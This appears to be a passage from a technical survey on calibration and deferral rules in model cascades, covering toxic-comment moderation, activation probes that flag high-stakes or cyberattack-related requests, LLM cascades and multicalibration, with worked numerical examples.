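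This is the earlier identity for a cascade's accuracy. The gain on the deferred comments equals the review efficiency (RE) because the simulated moderators are never wrong. BERT labelled 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments correctly. If moderators read 5% of the comments and BERT had mislabelled 60% of those, joint accuracy would be 95.3%, and the moderators would have caught 39% of BERT's errors.

Accuracy is a poor measure when toxic comments are rare. On the news sites, BERT labelled 96.3% of the comments correctly, but a program that called every comment harmless would have labelled 97.5% correctly. The researchers therefore preferred a joint AUROC, which measures how well the whole system separates toxic comments from harmless ones after the reviewed comments receive their correct labels.

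Reviewing comments in order of uncertainty consistently gave a higher joint AUROC than reviewing them in order of toxicity. On Wikipedia, changing the order of review helped more than any change in how the score was computed. The joint AUROC rose by only about 0.01, but review efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points. A comment with a toxicity score of 0.99 is almost certainly toxic, so a moderator who reads it usually confirms the classifier's label.

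Review by uncertainty caught more errors than review by toxicity until moderators were reading about 15% of the comments on Wikipedia, or about 2% on the news sites. Most of the errors were harmless comments that the classifier had called toxic. Under review by toxicity, moderators catch all of those errors once they can read every comment with a score above 0.5, whereas under review by uncertainty they spend part of their time on comments just below 0.5. Toxic comments are rarer on the news sites, so fewer comments score above 0.5 and moderators can get through them by reading a smaller share of all comments.

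Calibration error poorly predicted how well a classifier worked with the moderators. The table shows results on Wikipedia for classifiers trained with log loss. The last two columns measure how well uncertainty identifies the classifier's errors. The AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) summarises review efficiency as moderators read more comments and catch more errors.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Finding errors, AUPRC | Finding errors, AUROC |
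|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.3% | 0.0245 | 0.4053 | 0.9230 |
| Ten runs with random parts off | 92.7% | 0.0198 | 0.4020 | 0.9282 |
| Ensemble of ten BERTs | 92.3% | 0.0235 | 0.4045 | 0.9245 |
| SNGP | 92.3% | 0.0280 | 0.4063 | 0.9238 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 92.3% | 0.0281 | 0.4158 | 0.9249 |

The methods' ranking by AUPRC is the exact reverse of their ranking by ECE, so the worst-calibrated method has the best AUPRC. AUPRC also predicted which methods had the highest review efficiency when moderators could read only a few comments. But the differences are small, and AUPRC favours classifiers that make more errors, because moderators then have more errors to find. The method with the lowest ECE has the best AUROC, which does not depend on the number of errors.

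The researchers also trained each classifier with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily. On Wikipedia, the SNGP ensemble trained with focal loss had the best joint AUROC and the lowest ECE of all ten classifiers, 0.0075. On the news sites, the BERT ensemble trained with focal loss had the best joint AUROC, even though its ECE was the highest, 0.20. It was also the best of the ten at ranking comments by toxicity, which apparently mattered more than its poor calibration.

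Real moderators make mistakes, probably more often on the ambiguous comments that score near 0.5. In the simulation, moderators are assumed to be always correct, which favours review by uncertainty because there is no need to predict where the second stage will fail. Kivlichan and colleagues also point out that a site may require a moderator to approve every removal, and suggest that such a site could try sending moderators a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

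### High-stakes conversations

Later studies defer to a language model instead of a moderator. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) monitored conversations with Llama-3.3-70B for signs that its answers could have serious consequences, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. Their classifier is a probe on the hidden states that Llama already computes as it replies. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while rereading the conversation with a model of Llama's size takes about 140 billion.

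The probe was trained on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested on six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and requests to use software tools. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe found 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model found 55%. Neither is good enough to block conversations by itself. In a cascade, a false alarm from the probe only triggers a call to the second model, so the operator can accept many more false alarms.

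The deferral rule ranks all conversations by the probe's score and sends on the $k$% nearest the middle of the ranking, from percentile $50 - k/2$ to percentile $50 + k/2$. With $k = 20$, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Each of them gets the average of the two models' scores, and the rest keep the probe's score.

McKenzie and colleagues centre their deferral rule on the median score instead of 0.5 because the probe is imperfectly calibrated. In most of their reliability diagrams, the curve lies above the diagonal, so the probe underestimates how many conversations are high-stakes. Suppose half of the conversations with a score of 0.3 are high-stakes. The probe is then least certain at 0.3, and most conversations with a score of 0.5 are high-stakes. A rule centred on 0.5 would therefore defer conversations where the probe is less uncertain. An operator can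 compute the median from recent scores without labels, but would need labelled conversations to find the score where the probe is least certain.

The median is a good substitute here because the researchers gave every test set equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If only 50 of 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, a probe that ranked them well would place the doubtful cases around rank 950, counting up from the lowest score. With $k = 10$, the rule would send the conversations ranked 451 to 550 to the stronger model, and nearly all of them would be clearly low-stakes. An operator who knew roughly what share of conversations were high-stakes could centre the rule on the matching percentile, here the 95th. Platt scaling on a few hundred labelled conversations would locate the point of greatest uncertainty directly.

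For most second models, the cascade had a higher average AUROC than either model alone. When the second model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40% of the conversations worked as well as running it on all of them. The strongest second model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did at least as well alone as in any cascade, but the cascade came close with a fraction of the compute.

Part of the gain comes from averaging two scores with different errors, which can help even when the second model is weaker. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but combining the two still beat the probe alone. The researchers acknowledge that averaging only works if the two scores are on comparable scales. If the language model's scores are almost always 0.01 or 0.99 while the probe's stay between 0.3 and 0.7, the language model's score determines the outcome in nearly every deferred case. With a prompted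 Gemma-3-1B, the cascade did much worse than the probe alone.

The test sets also lacked the hardest cases, for which a second opinion would matter most. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers removed every one that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. The rule would also miss some of the probe's errors. One of the difficult prompts that the researchers wrote to test the probe was about whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit, and the probe classified it as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". If such a word pushes the score far above the median, the second model never reads the conversation.

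McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend sending the middle of the ranking to a second model in a real system, where a high-stakes label would serve as a reason to examine the conversation further, not as the final answer.

### Screening for misuse at Google DeepMind

A rule with two thresholds avoids the median's dependence on balanced data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a difficult task because these requests closely resemble ordinary security work. A probe on Gemini's hidden states scores each request. The system treats the request as harmless if the score is at or below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is at or above the upper one. If the score falls in between, the system sends the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns a final verdict without a probability.

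If the score is a calibrated probability, the thresholds follow from the costs, as in Chow's rule. Let a missed attack cost $a$, a false alarm cost $b$, and a deferral cost $d$, which includes the average cost of the second model's errors. Calling a request harmless costs $ap$ on average, and calling it harmful costs $b(1-p)$. Deferral is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{d}{a} < p < 1 - \frac{d}{b}$$

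With $a = 5$, $b = 50$ and $d = 1$, the system should defer requests that score between 0.2 and 0.98. The range is far from symmetric around 0.5 because raising an alarm requires much stronger evidence than letting a request pass.

Kramár and colleagues instead choose the thresholds by counting errors on labelled requests, so the score does not need to be calibrated. They start by deferring every request, then return requests to the probe from both ends of the ranking, counting those from the bottom as harmless and those from the top as harmful. At each step, they choose the end that adds fewer errors per call avoided. The table applies this to eight invented requests, with every error counted equally.

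| Probe's score | Request | Gemini's verdict | Change in errors if the probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | harmless | right | 0 |
| 0.03 | harmless | wrong | −1 |
| 0.10 | harmless | right | 0 |
| 0.30 | harmful | right | +1 |
| 0.45 | harmless | right | +1 |
| 0.70 | harmful | right | 0 |
| 0.90 | harmful | wrong | −1 |
| 0.98 | harmful | right | 0 |

Deferring all eight requests gives two errors. If the probe classifies the requests with the three lowest and three highest scores, the system makes no errors and needs only two calls to Gemini. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 would produce this split. Deferring more requests would eventually reintroduce Gemini's errors on the requests scored 0.03 and 0.90. The full procedure also smooths out irregular steps by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but a single fixed pair is enough to achieve the lowest error.

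The researchers scored each system by a weighted average of its error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. The probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. The probe wrongly flagged fewer short security questions than Flash (6.7% compared with 14.1%) but more short ordinary requests (0.7% compared with 0.3%).

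A cascade that deferred about 8% of requests had a lower error than either model alone. An appendix gives the deferred share as about 3%, so the exact number of calls is unclear. A cascade can also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Deferring beyond the best point raised the error, as in the invented example, because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's on requests the probe had classified better. Flash was also a better second model than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost. Pro alone had an error of 2.21%.

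The advantage over the single models could be due to chance, because the 95% error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The probe's error bars reflect the luck in picking the best of 100 training runs, and Flash's reflect the limited number of test requests. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error by trying thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point is probably somewhat optimistic.

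The result also depends on the weights. In an earlier version of the measure, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The probe's error was then 0.88%, lower than the 1.32% of Flash, the supposedly stronger model. An operator who cared that much more about false alarms than about missed attacks would have less reason to defer.

### What each study assumed about calibration

None of these systems requires the score to equal the true probability at every level. The table compares what each one does need.

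| Task | Cases sent on | What the score must satisfy | Who decides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment moderation | scores nearest 0.5 | errors are most common near 0.5 and equally common at equal distances on both sides | the moderator |
| High-stakes conversations | ranks nearest the median | the order is right, about half the cases are high-stakes, and both models' scores are on similar scales | the average of both scores |
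| Misuse screening | scores between two fitted thresholds | the order is right, and scores keep their meaning after the thresholds are set | the language model |

Review by uncertainty depends most on the score's actual values. It treats scores of 0.3 and 0.7 as equally uncertain, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for both. If 40% of the comments at 0.3 are toxic and 90% of those at 0.7 are, the classifier is wrong about 40% of the first group and only 10% of the second, so moderators should read the comments at 0.3 first. Platt scaling would correct the scores to 0.4 and 0.9, which would put the comments in that order.

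Platt scaling can change which comments are most uncertain even though it never changes the order of the scores. With two labels, uncertainty depends on the distance from 0.5, and Platt scaling can shift scores relative to that point. Temperature scaling with two labels cannot change which comments are most uncertain, because it leaves 0.5 where it is and moves scores on both sides symmetrically. In this example it might lower the ECE, but it would not improve the choice of comments to review.

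Fitted thresholds remove the need for a correction, but they depend on labelled examples that resemble later traffic. Kramár and colleagues deliberately set their decision thresholds using ordinary requests unrelated to coding, although the ordinary requests in their test were all about coding. They used about 8,300 ordinary requests and 483 attacks to set the thresholds, far more labelled examples than many businesses could collect.

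### Cascades with raw and calibrated confidence

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, tested calibration directly by running the same cascade twice, once with raw confidence and once with corrected confidence. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on five sets of tasks, which covered programming, school mathematics and science, and the multiple-choice test MMLU.

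Their rule takes validation questions that both models have answered, groups them by the small model's confidence, and computes how much higher the large model's average confidence is in each group. It sends a new question to the large model if the question falls into a group where this difference is large. The following invented numbers show how miscalibration can make the rule choose the wrong model.

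| Group | Small model's confidence | Large model's confidence | Difference | Small model's accuracy | Large model's accuracy | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

With raw confidence, the rule defers group B first, although the large model would help three times as much with group A. Calibrating both models replaces each confidence with the corresponding accuracy, so the rule defers group A first.

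Calibrated confidence did better than raw confidence on all five sets, whatever share of questions the small model kept. On ImageNet photographs, the two did about equally well because the small image model was already well calibrated. The calibration method hardly mattered. Hao and colleagues measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that the cascade closed, averaged over all budgets. Random deferral would score 0.5. On MMLU, the cascade scored 0.701 with histogram binning, temperature scaling or Platt scaling. The calibration did not have to be very accurate either, since it only reduced the small model's ECE on MMLU from 0.18 to 0.09.

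These results support calibration for a rule that subtracts one model's confidence from another's. They provide less evidence about the common rule that defers when the small model's confidence is below a threshold, because the experiments did not test that rule. The validation questions have known answers, so the rule could use both models' measured accuracy in each group instead of confidence differences.

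Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, also correct each model's confidence with its own temperature. Their cascade accepts the small model's answer when its corrected confidence is at least the large model's overall accuracy. On six multiple-choice tests, the cascade averaged 70.4%, compared with 69.1% for the large model alone, and avoided about 47% of the calls to that model. Because the small model runs on every question, total computation fell by only about 16%.

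It is hard to tell how much calibration contributed. A cascade that used the raw margin between the top two answers averaged 69.7% at a similar cost. But Zhang and colleagues also combine the two models' outputs on many deferred questions, and this alone could explain the difference.

*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) reports one of the larger gains among cascades closer to ordinary text classification. It fine-tuned a small encoder to answer biomedical questions by choosing from a list of options. The encoder was more accurate than the language model Gemma-4-31B on the kinds of task it had trained on (70.2% against 65.7%), but much less accurate on new ones (31.0% against 52.6%). Sending Gemma the 20% of questions on which the encoder had the lowest temperature-scaled confidence raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 68.4%, while Gemma alone reached 62.1%.

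Gemma could evidently answer many of the low-confidence questions that the encoder could not. Temperature scaling may not have been necessary for the gain, because a rule that defers a fixed share of questions uses only the order of the confidences.

A small model's confidence can also be useless for ranking its answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades that grade educational assessments and defer according to the confidence a small model states in words. With Claude Haiku as the small model, the cascade agreed with the correct grades as well as the large model did, at 76% lower cost. Haiku's confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042, and separated right grades from wrong ones. Gemini Lite gave almost the same high confidence for every grade, so its confidence could not be used to choose which ones to defer, and rescaling would not have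 changed that. The cascade with Gemini Lite saved money but lost accuracy.

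## Does deferral need calibrated confidence?

The usual case for calibrating a classifier before it defers has three premises:

1. A system should defer a message when the expected gain exceeds the cost of the call.
2. The gain depends on the chance that the small model's label for this message is right.
3. The reported confidence gives that chance only if it is calibrated.

Deferral often requires only ranking messages by their chance, so the argument that it needs calibrated confidence depends on an unstated assumption that the system must estimate how large each chance is. The argument's first premise is the optimal rule derived earlier. Its third premise is true as stated, because a classifier that reported the true chance for every message would be calibrated.

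### Thresholds tuned on labelled messages

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes between learning an informative score, calibrating it, and applying a threshold to it. An engineer with labelled messages can skip the calibration. As an invented example, suppose both models have labelled 1,000 old messages whose intents are known, and the engineer considers 20 calls to the large model as bad as one error.

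| Small model's confidence | Messages | Small model right | Large model right | Correct labels gained by deferring | Cost of calls, in errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 97% | 92% | −20 | 20 | −40 |
| 0.97 | 300 | 90% | 91% | 3 | 15 | −12 |
| 0.92 | 200 | 75% | 88% | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 50% | 80% | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Deferring the 300 messages in the last two rows gives the largest net gain, so any threshold between 0.92 and 0.97 is best. The cascade then labels 914 messages correctly, compared with 858 for the small model alone.

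The small model is overconfident in every row, by as much as 30 points in the last. If the engineer corrects this, the four confidences become 0.97, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, and the best threshold lies between 0.75 and 0.90. This threshold defers the same 300 messages, so the accuracy and the bill stay the same. As with abstention, this holds for any strictly increasing correction.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that a language model trained by reinforcement learning was so overconfident on medical exam questions that its best temperature was about 47.9. Correcting with this temperature squeezed the model's confidences from between 0.5 and 1 to between 0.50 and 0.62, but the risk–coverage curve stayed the same.

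*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found the same thing in content moderation. It tested six general-purpose language models on whether to flag about 1,400 texts. The texts came from seven collections, and about half were harmful. Every model was overconfident. Temperature scaling, with one temperature per model, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to between a third and a sixth of its original value, but it changed no decisions and left the texts in the same order of confidence.

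Temperature scaling with three or more labels is an exception because it can change how some messages rank by confidence, but this made little difference in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments. They argue that reordering is rare because two messages have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since two messages swap order if such a temperature lies between 1 and the fitted value.

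### When the order is not enough

An operator without labelled messages has to compute the threshold from costs, and then the confidence values matter. In the example, the large model is right about 90% of the time overall. Subtracting the cost of a call, 0.05, gives a threshold of 0.85. With the calibrated confidences, this threshold defers the right 300 messages. With the original ones, it defers only the 100 messages at 0.80, and the cascade gets 888 labels right instead of 914. The 200 saved calls are worth only 10 errors, fewer than the 26 added.

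A change in price is a weaker reason to calibrate when a new threshold can be found from saved data. If the cost of a call rose to 0.20 errors, only the last row would still be worth deferring, and a calibrated system would lower its threshold from 0.85 to 0.70. An engineer who had kept the labelled messages and both models' answers could instead search for a new threshold in seconds, without calibrating.

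Costs that differ from message to message are harder to handle this way. Suppose an error costs the business the value of the customer's order, and the large model is always right. The system should first defer the message with the highest expected loss, which is the order's value times the chance of error. Here are two messages, with the corrections from the earlier example of 100 predictions:

| Order value | Confidence | Expected loss | Corrected confidence | Corrected expected loss |
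|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.95 | $1.00 | 0.85 | $3.00 |
| $4 | 0.70 | $1.20 | 0.65 | $1.40 |

Correcting the confidences moves the $20 order into first place, ahead of the $4 order. The correction is strictly increasing, so it preserves the ranking of the confidences themselves, but it can change the ranking when a rule multiplies them by another quantity. It can also change the ranking when a rule subtracts one model's confidence from another's, which is why calibration helped Hao and colleagues' cascade.

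Forecasts of errors also depend on the confidence values. In the example of 1,000 messages, the small model keeps the 700 with a confidence of at least 0.97. Its original confidences imply 13 errors among them, but it makes 42. Spending is easier to predict because an operator can count how many recent messages fall below the threshold without labels or calibration.

Calibration does affect the budget if the operator starts from an accuracy target. Suppose at most 3% of the labels the small model keeps may be wrong. Judging by the original confidences, the small model can keep the first two rows, and the operator pays for 300 calls to the stronger model. In fact only the first row meets the target, so the operator must pay for 600 calls.

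### One threshold for several models or labels

Calibration puts the confidence scores of different models on a common scale. In Hu's test, the best temperature was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a raw confidence of 0.95 corresponds to 0.75 for OLMo and 0.58 for Llama. If a company replaced OLMo with Llama and kept its threshold of 0.95, it would start to accept decisions with a corrected confidence as low as 0.58. To keep the minimum at 0.75, it would need a threshold of 0.99995.

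However, a single temperature does not put confidence in the two labels on a common scale. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. These rates imply that about 82% of OLMo's "flag" decisions were right, but only 63% of its "do not flag" decisions. Temperature scaling treats both labels alike, so it cannot correct confidence that is too low for one and too high for the other. An engineer could instead use a separate threshold for each label, or Platt scaling, which can shift the scores towards one label.

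Even a correction for each label works only for a particular mix of harmful and harmless texts. If 5% of the texts were harmful instead of half, only 20% of OLMo's "flag" decisions would be right at the same error rates. A threshold tuned on the balanced texts would fail for the same reason, so calibration has no advantage over it when the mix changes.

The same problem can arise between tasks. The probes that Radharapu and colleagues fitted to language-model judges gave confidence scores that were too low on the easier questions of RewardBench, so a system with one threshold for all tasks would send too many of those questions to a stronger judge.

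Separate thresholds avoid these problems without calibration, as they did for the languages in Vangala and Navya's experiment. Both methods need labelled examples from each language, label or model. Calibration is more convenient because, once the confidences share a scale, the operator can change one threshold instead of tuning dozens.

### Do better-calibrated scores find more errors?

If a tuned threshold depends on the order of the confidence scores, calibration could help by improving that order. Several studies have tested this, and most found no improvement or a loss.

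Corrections fitted after training can make informative and uninformative confidence scores look equally good. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examined language models that interpret another model's internal activations, in a task built around 20 secret words. It fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to a random half of the samples. On the other half, almost every confidence score then had an ECE close to zero, even scores that carried very little information about which answers were right. Only AUROC still separated good scores from poor ones. Fitting the corrections on ten words and testing them on the other ten was harder, because some words were more difficult than others.

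*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that recalibration made ranking worse. Temperature scaling lowered the AUROC of three language models by 0.006 to 0.017, and Platt scaling lowered Llama's by 0.029, to 0.481. The paper describes this as an inherent drawback of recalibrating overconfident models. But a strictly increasing correction to a single confidence score leaves its AUROC unchanged, so the drop cannot be inherent in that case. Rounding, different test samples, or a negative slope in Platt scaling are more likely explanations. A negative slope reverses the ranking, and it can easily occur when the original score is barely better than chance.

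Methods that change training, by contrast, produce a new network that ranks inputs by confidence in a new order. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained image classifiers with several methods known to improve calibration. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, while label smoothing and focal loss work as described earlier. They trained each network three times and measured how well its confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC.

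| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the ECE of ResNet110 from 0.041 to 0.030 but also lowered the AUROC by almost 0.04. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC by more than twice as much. Differences in accuracy do not explain these drops, because the reported risk–coverage figures imply an error rate of about 6% for all three versions of the network. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing mainly reduced the confidence of correct predictions. This brought average confidence closer to accuracy but made the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more.

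Some calibration methods did little harm to error detection. Focal loss cut the same network's ECE to 0.016 and hardly changed its AUROC. Temperature scaling made error detection slightly worse when the researchers fitted the temperature on validation images, and negligibly better when they fitted it on the test images.

The follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports similar results on ImageNet and for methods designed to detect unfamiliar images. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks with suitable techniques. Rabanser and Papernot mention earlier work in which temperature scaling slightly improved ranking, and a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered the AUROC.

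Most of this evidence comes from images, and text classifiers may behave differently. In Kivlichan and colleagues' moderation experiment, the best system on Wikipedia comments used focal loss and had the lowest ECE. Rabanser and Papernot repeated their test on multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma 3 4B. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without bringing the ranking closer to perfect, whereas averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

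Hu's results show that ECE can be a misleading guide to which score to use. All six models could also output a confidence rating from 1 to 10. For every model, this rating had a lower ECE than the probability of the chosen option, but the probability was better at ranking errors. This may be partly because a ten-point scale creates many ties.

ECE was no better for choosing a model. The table compares two models, and its last column gives the error rate after a person takes over the half of the texts with the lowest confidence.

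| Model | ECE | Error rate, all texts | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |

OLMo was better calibrated, but review removed about half of Gemma's errors per text and less than a quarter of OLMo's.

### A calibrated confidence is an average

The argument's third premise is that calibration is necessary for the confidence to equal the chance of being right. People often read it as if calibration were also sufficient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues quote several papers that make this mistake, and give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients. Half of them could be certain to have cancer while the other half have a risk of 0.2.

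They also show that a classifier can be calibrated and have the best possible accuracy, yet assign the wrong probability to every input. Its accuracy is the best possible as long as each assigned probability is on the same side of 0.5 as the true one. A deferral threshold is usually well above 0.5, so probability errors that don't change the labels can still send the wrong messages to the large model.

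In the earlier example of grouping loss, perfectly calibrated confidence can lead to unnecessary calls to the large model. The small model reports 0.8 for every message but is right about 95% of one kind and 65% of the other. Suppose the large model is right about 90% of both kinds, and a call costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors. The threshold is again 0.85, so the system defers everything. For every 100 messages, it gains 10 correct labels, and the calls cost the equivalent of 5 errors. If the small model instead reported 0.95 for the first kind and 0.65 for the second, its confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, but the system would defer only the second kind. It would then gain 12.5 correct labels, and the calls would cost the equivalent of 2.5 errors, for twice the net gain.

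### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups of messages as well as overall, is a partial answer. For every group $g$ and every confidence $v$,

$$P(\text{label right} \mid c = v,\ \text{message in } g) = v$$

If the groups include the two kinds of message in the example, their confidences must become 0.95 and 0.65, and the system defers the correct half of the messages. This changes the order of the messages by confidence, so it can also improve deferral with a tuned threshold. Ordinary rescaling cannot do this because it keeps the order the same.

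The groups may overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) considers texts about people, who each belong to several groups, and where a score can be calibrated over everyone but badly wrong for one sex. Calibrating every combination of features separately instead would soon leave too few examples for each. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, so 2,000 labelled messages would average about two per combination. Multicalibration only requires the confidence to be right for each feature on its own, and hundreds of messages may share a feature.

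Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *MCGrad*: engineers had to specify the groups by hand, the methods did not scale, and they could worsen other measures of performance. Their method addresses these problems, and Meta uses it in hundreds of production models. Meta's use of it shows that multicalibration is practical for a company with a lot of labelled data, but not that it improves deferral.

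An engineer can test for multicalibration without listing any groups. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1. If such a classifier gives label 1 a probability of $p$, its own estimate of its squared error is $p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.9$, that is 0.09. A second model, called a loss predictor, tries to estimate the error better, using the message or the classifier's internal representation $\varphi$. Its advantage $A$ is the amount by which it improves on the classifier's estimate:

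$$A = E\bigl[(\text{loss} - p(1-p))^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(\text{loss} - \text{predicted loss})^2\bigr]$$

The multicalibration error $M$ is the largest average product of $y - p$, where $y$ is the correct label, and a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on $\varphi$. A weight of 1 for messages in a group and 0 for all others measures the error in that group. Gollakota and colleagues prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \sqrt{\max A'}$$

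where the maximum on the left is over a chosen family of loss predictors and the one on the right is over a slightly larger family. The weights in $M$ come from the differences between the predictors' estimates and the classifier's own. An advantage of 0.02, for example, proves a multicalibration error of at least 0.01. If no predictor in the larger family has an advantage above 0.0001, the multicalibration error is at most 0.01.

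A correctness probe is closely related to a loss predictor. If a probe on the classifier's representation predicts correctness better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier is not multicalibrated with respect to that representation, and the messages on which the two disagree show where its confidence is miscalibrated. In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments, loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier's multicalibration error was higher.

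Rabanser and Papernot applied this test to image classifiers by training a small network to predict errors from the classifier's last representation. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage stayed close to zero throughout training. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, it grew substantially for a single classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but not for an ensemble of five. The single classifiers' representations therefore contained information about errors that was missing from their confidence.

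The test has a blind spot at $p = 0.5$. A classifier that always reports 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every message, so it predicts its own loss perfectly, however badly calibrated it is. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. For deferral, an engineer can more simply check whether a model can predict the difference between the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one) and the confidence.

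Multicalibration still does not give the chance that the classifier is right about a single message. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite proofs that such guarantees are impossible in general, and describe guarantees for groups as the compromise. The guarantee covers a group only if the chosen features can identify it and the calibration set contains enough examples of it. Messages about a product the business launched last week meet neither condition.

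Features that the small model never saw may help more than finer groups. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network to screen X-rays and also has the patient's medical history. Even if the network is multicalibrated with respect to the image, it may not be multicalibrated once the history is included. The online business similarly has its customers' order histories, which the small model never saw.

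### The stronger model's chance

Premise 2 leaves out the large model, but the optimal rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues depends on both models' chances of being right. Even knowing the small model's exact chance of being right is therefore not always enough to decide optimally when to defer.

The benefit of deferring depends on the difference between the two models' chances of being right. Calibrating a separate estimate for each model is neither necessary nor sufficient to get that difference right. Suppose the small model's confidence is 0.80 and it is right 70% of the time, while the estimate for the large model is 0.95 and it is right 85% of the time. Both estimates are 10 points too high, but the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the estimated gain of 0.15 is correct.

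Now suppose that both estimates are perfectly calibrated, at 0.70 for the small model and 0.80 for the large one, but the messages are of two equally common kinds:

| Kind of message | Small model right | Large model right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the company's own product names | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Describes a problem in everyday words | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Average of both | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

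If each call counts as 0.05 errors, the system defers every message, because the average gain of 0.10 is higher. The net gain is 5 correct labels per 100 messages. Deferring only the messages written in everyday words would give 17.5.

The predicted gain from deferring should therefore be calibrated, meaning that its average within each group of messages should equal the average actual gain. An engineer can check this on labelled messages that both models have answered by counting how often only the large model was right and how often only the small one was. If the small model is right more often than the large one in some group, the system should let the small model handle those messages even when the small model's confidence is low.
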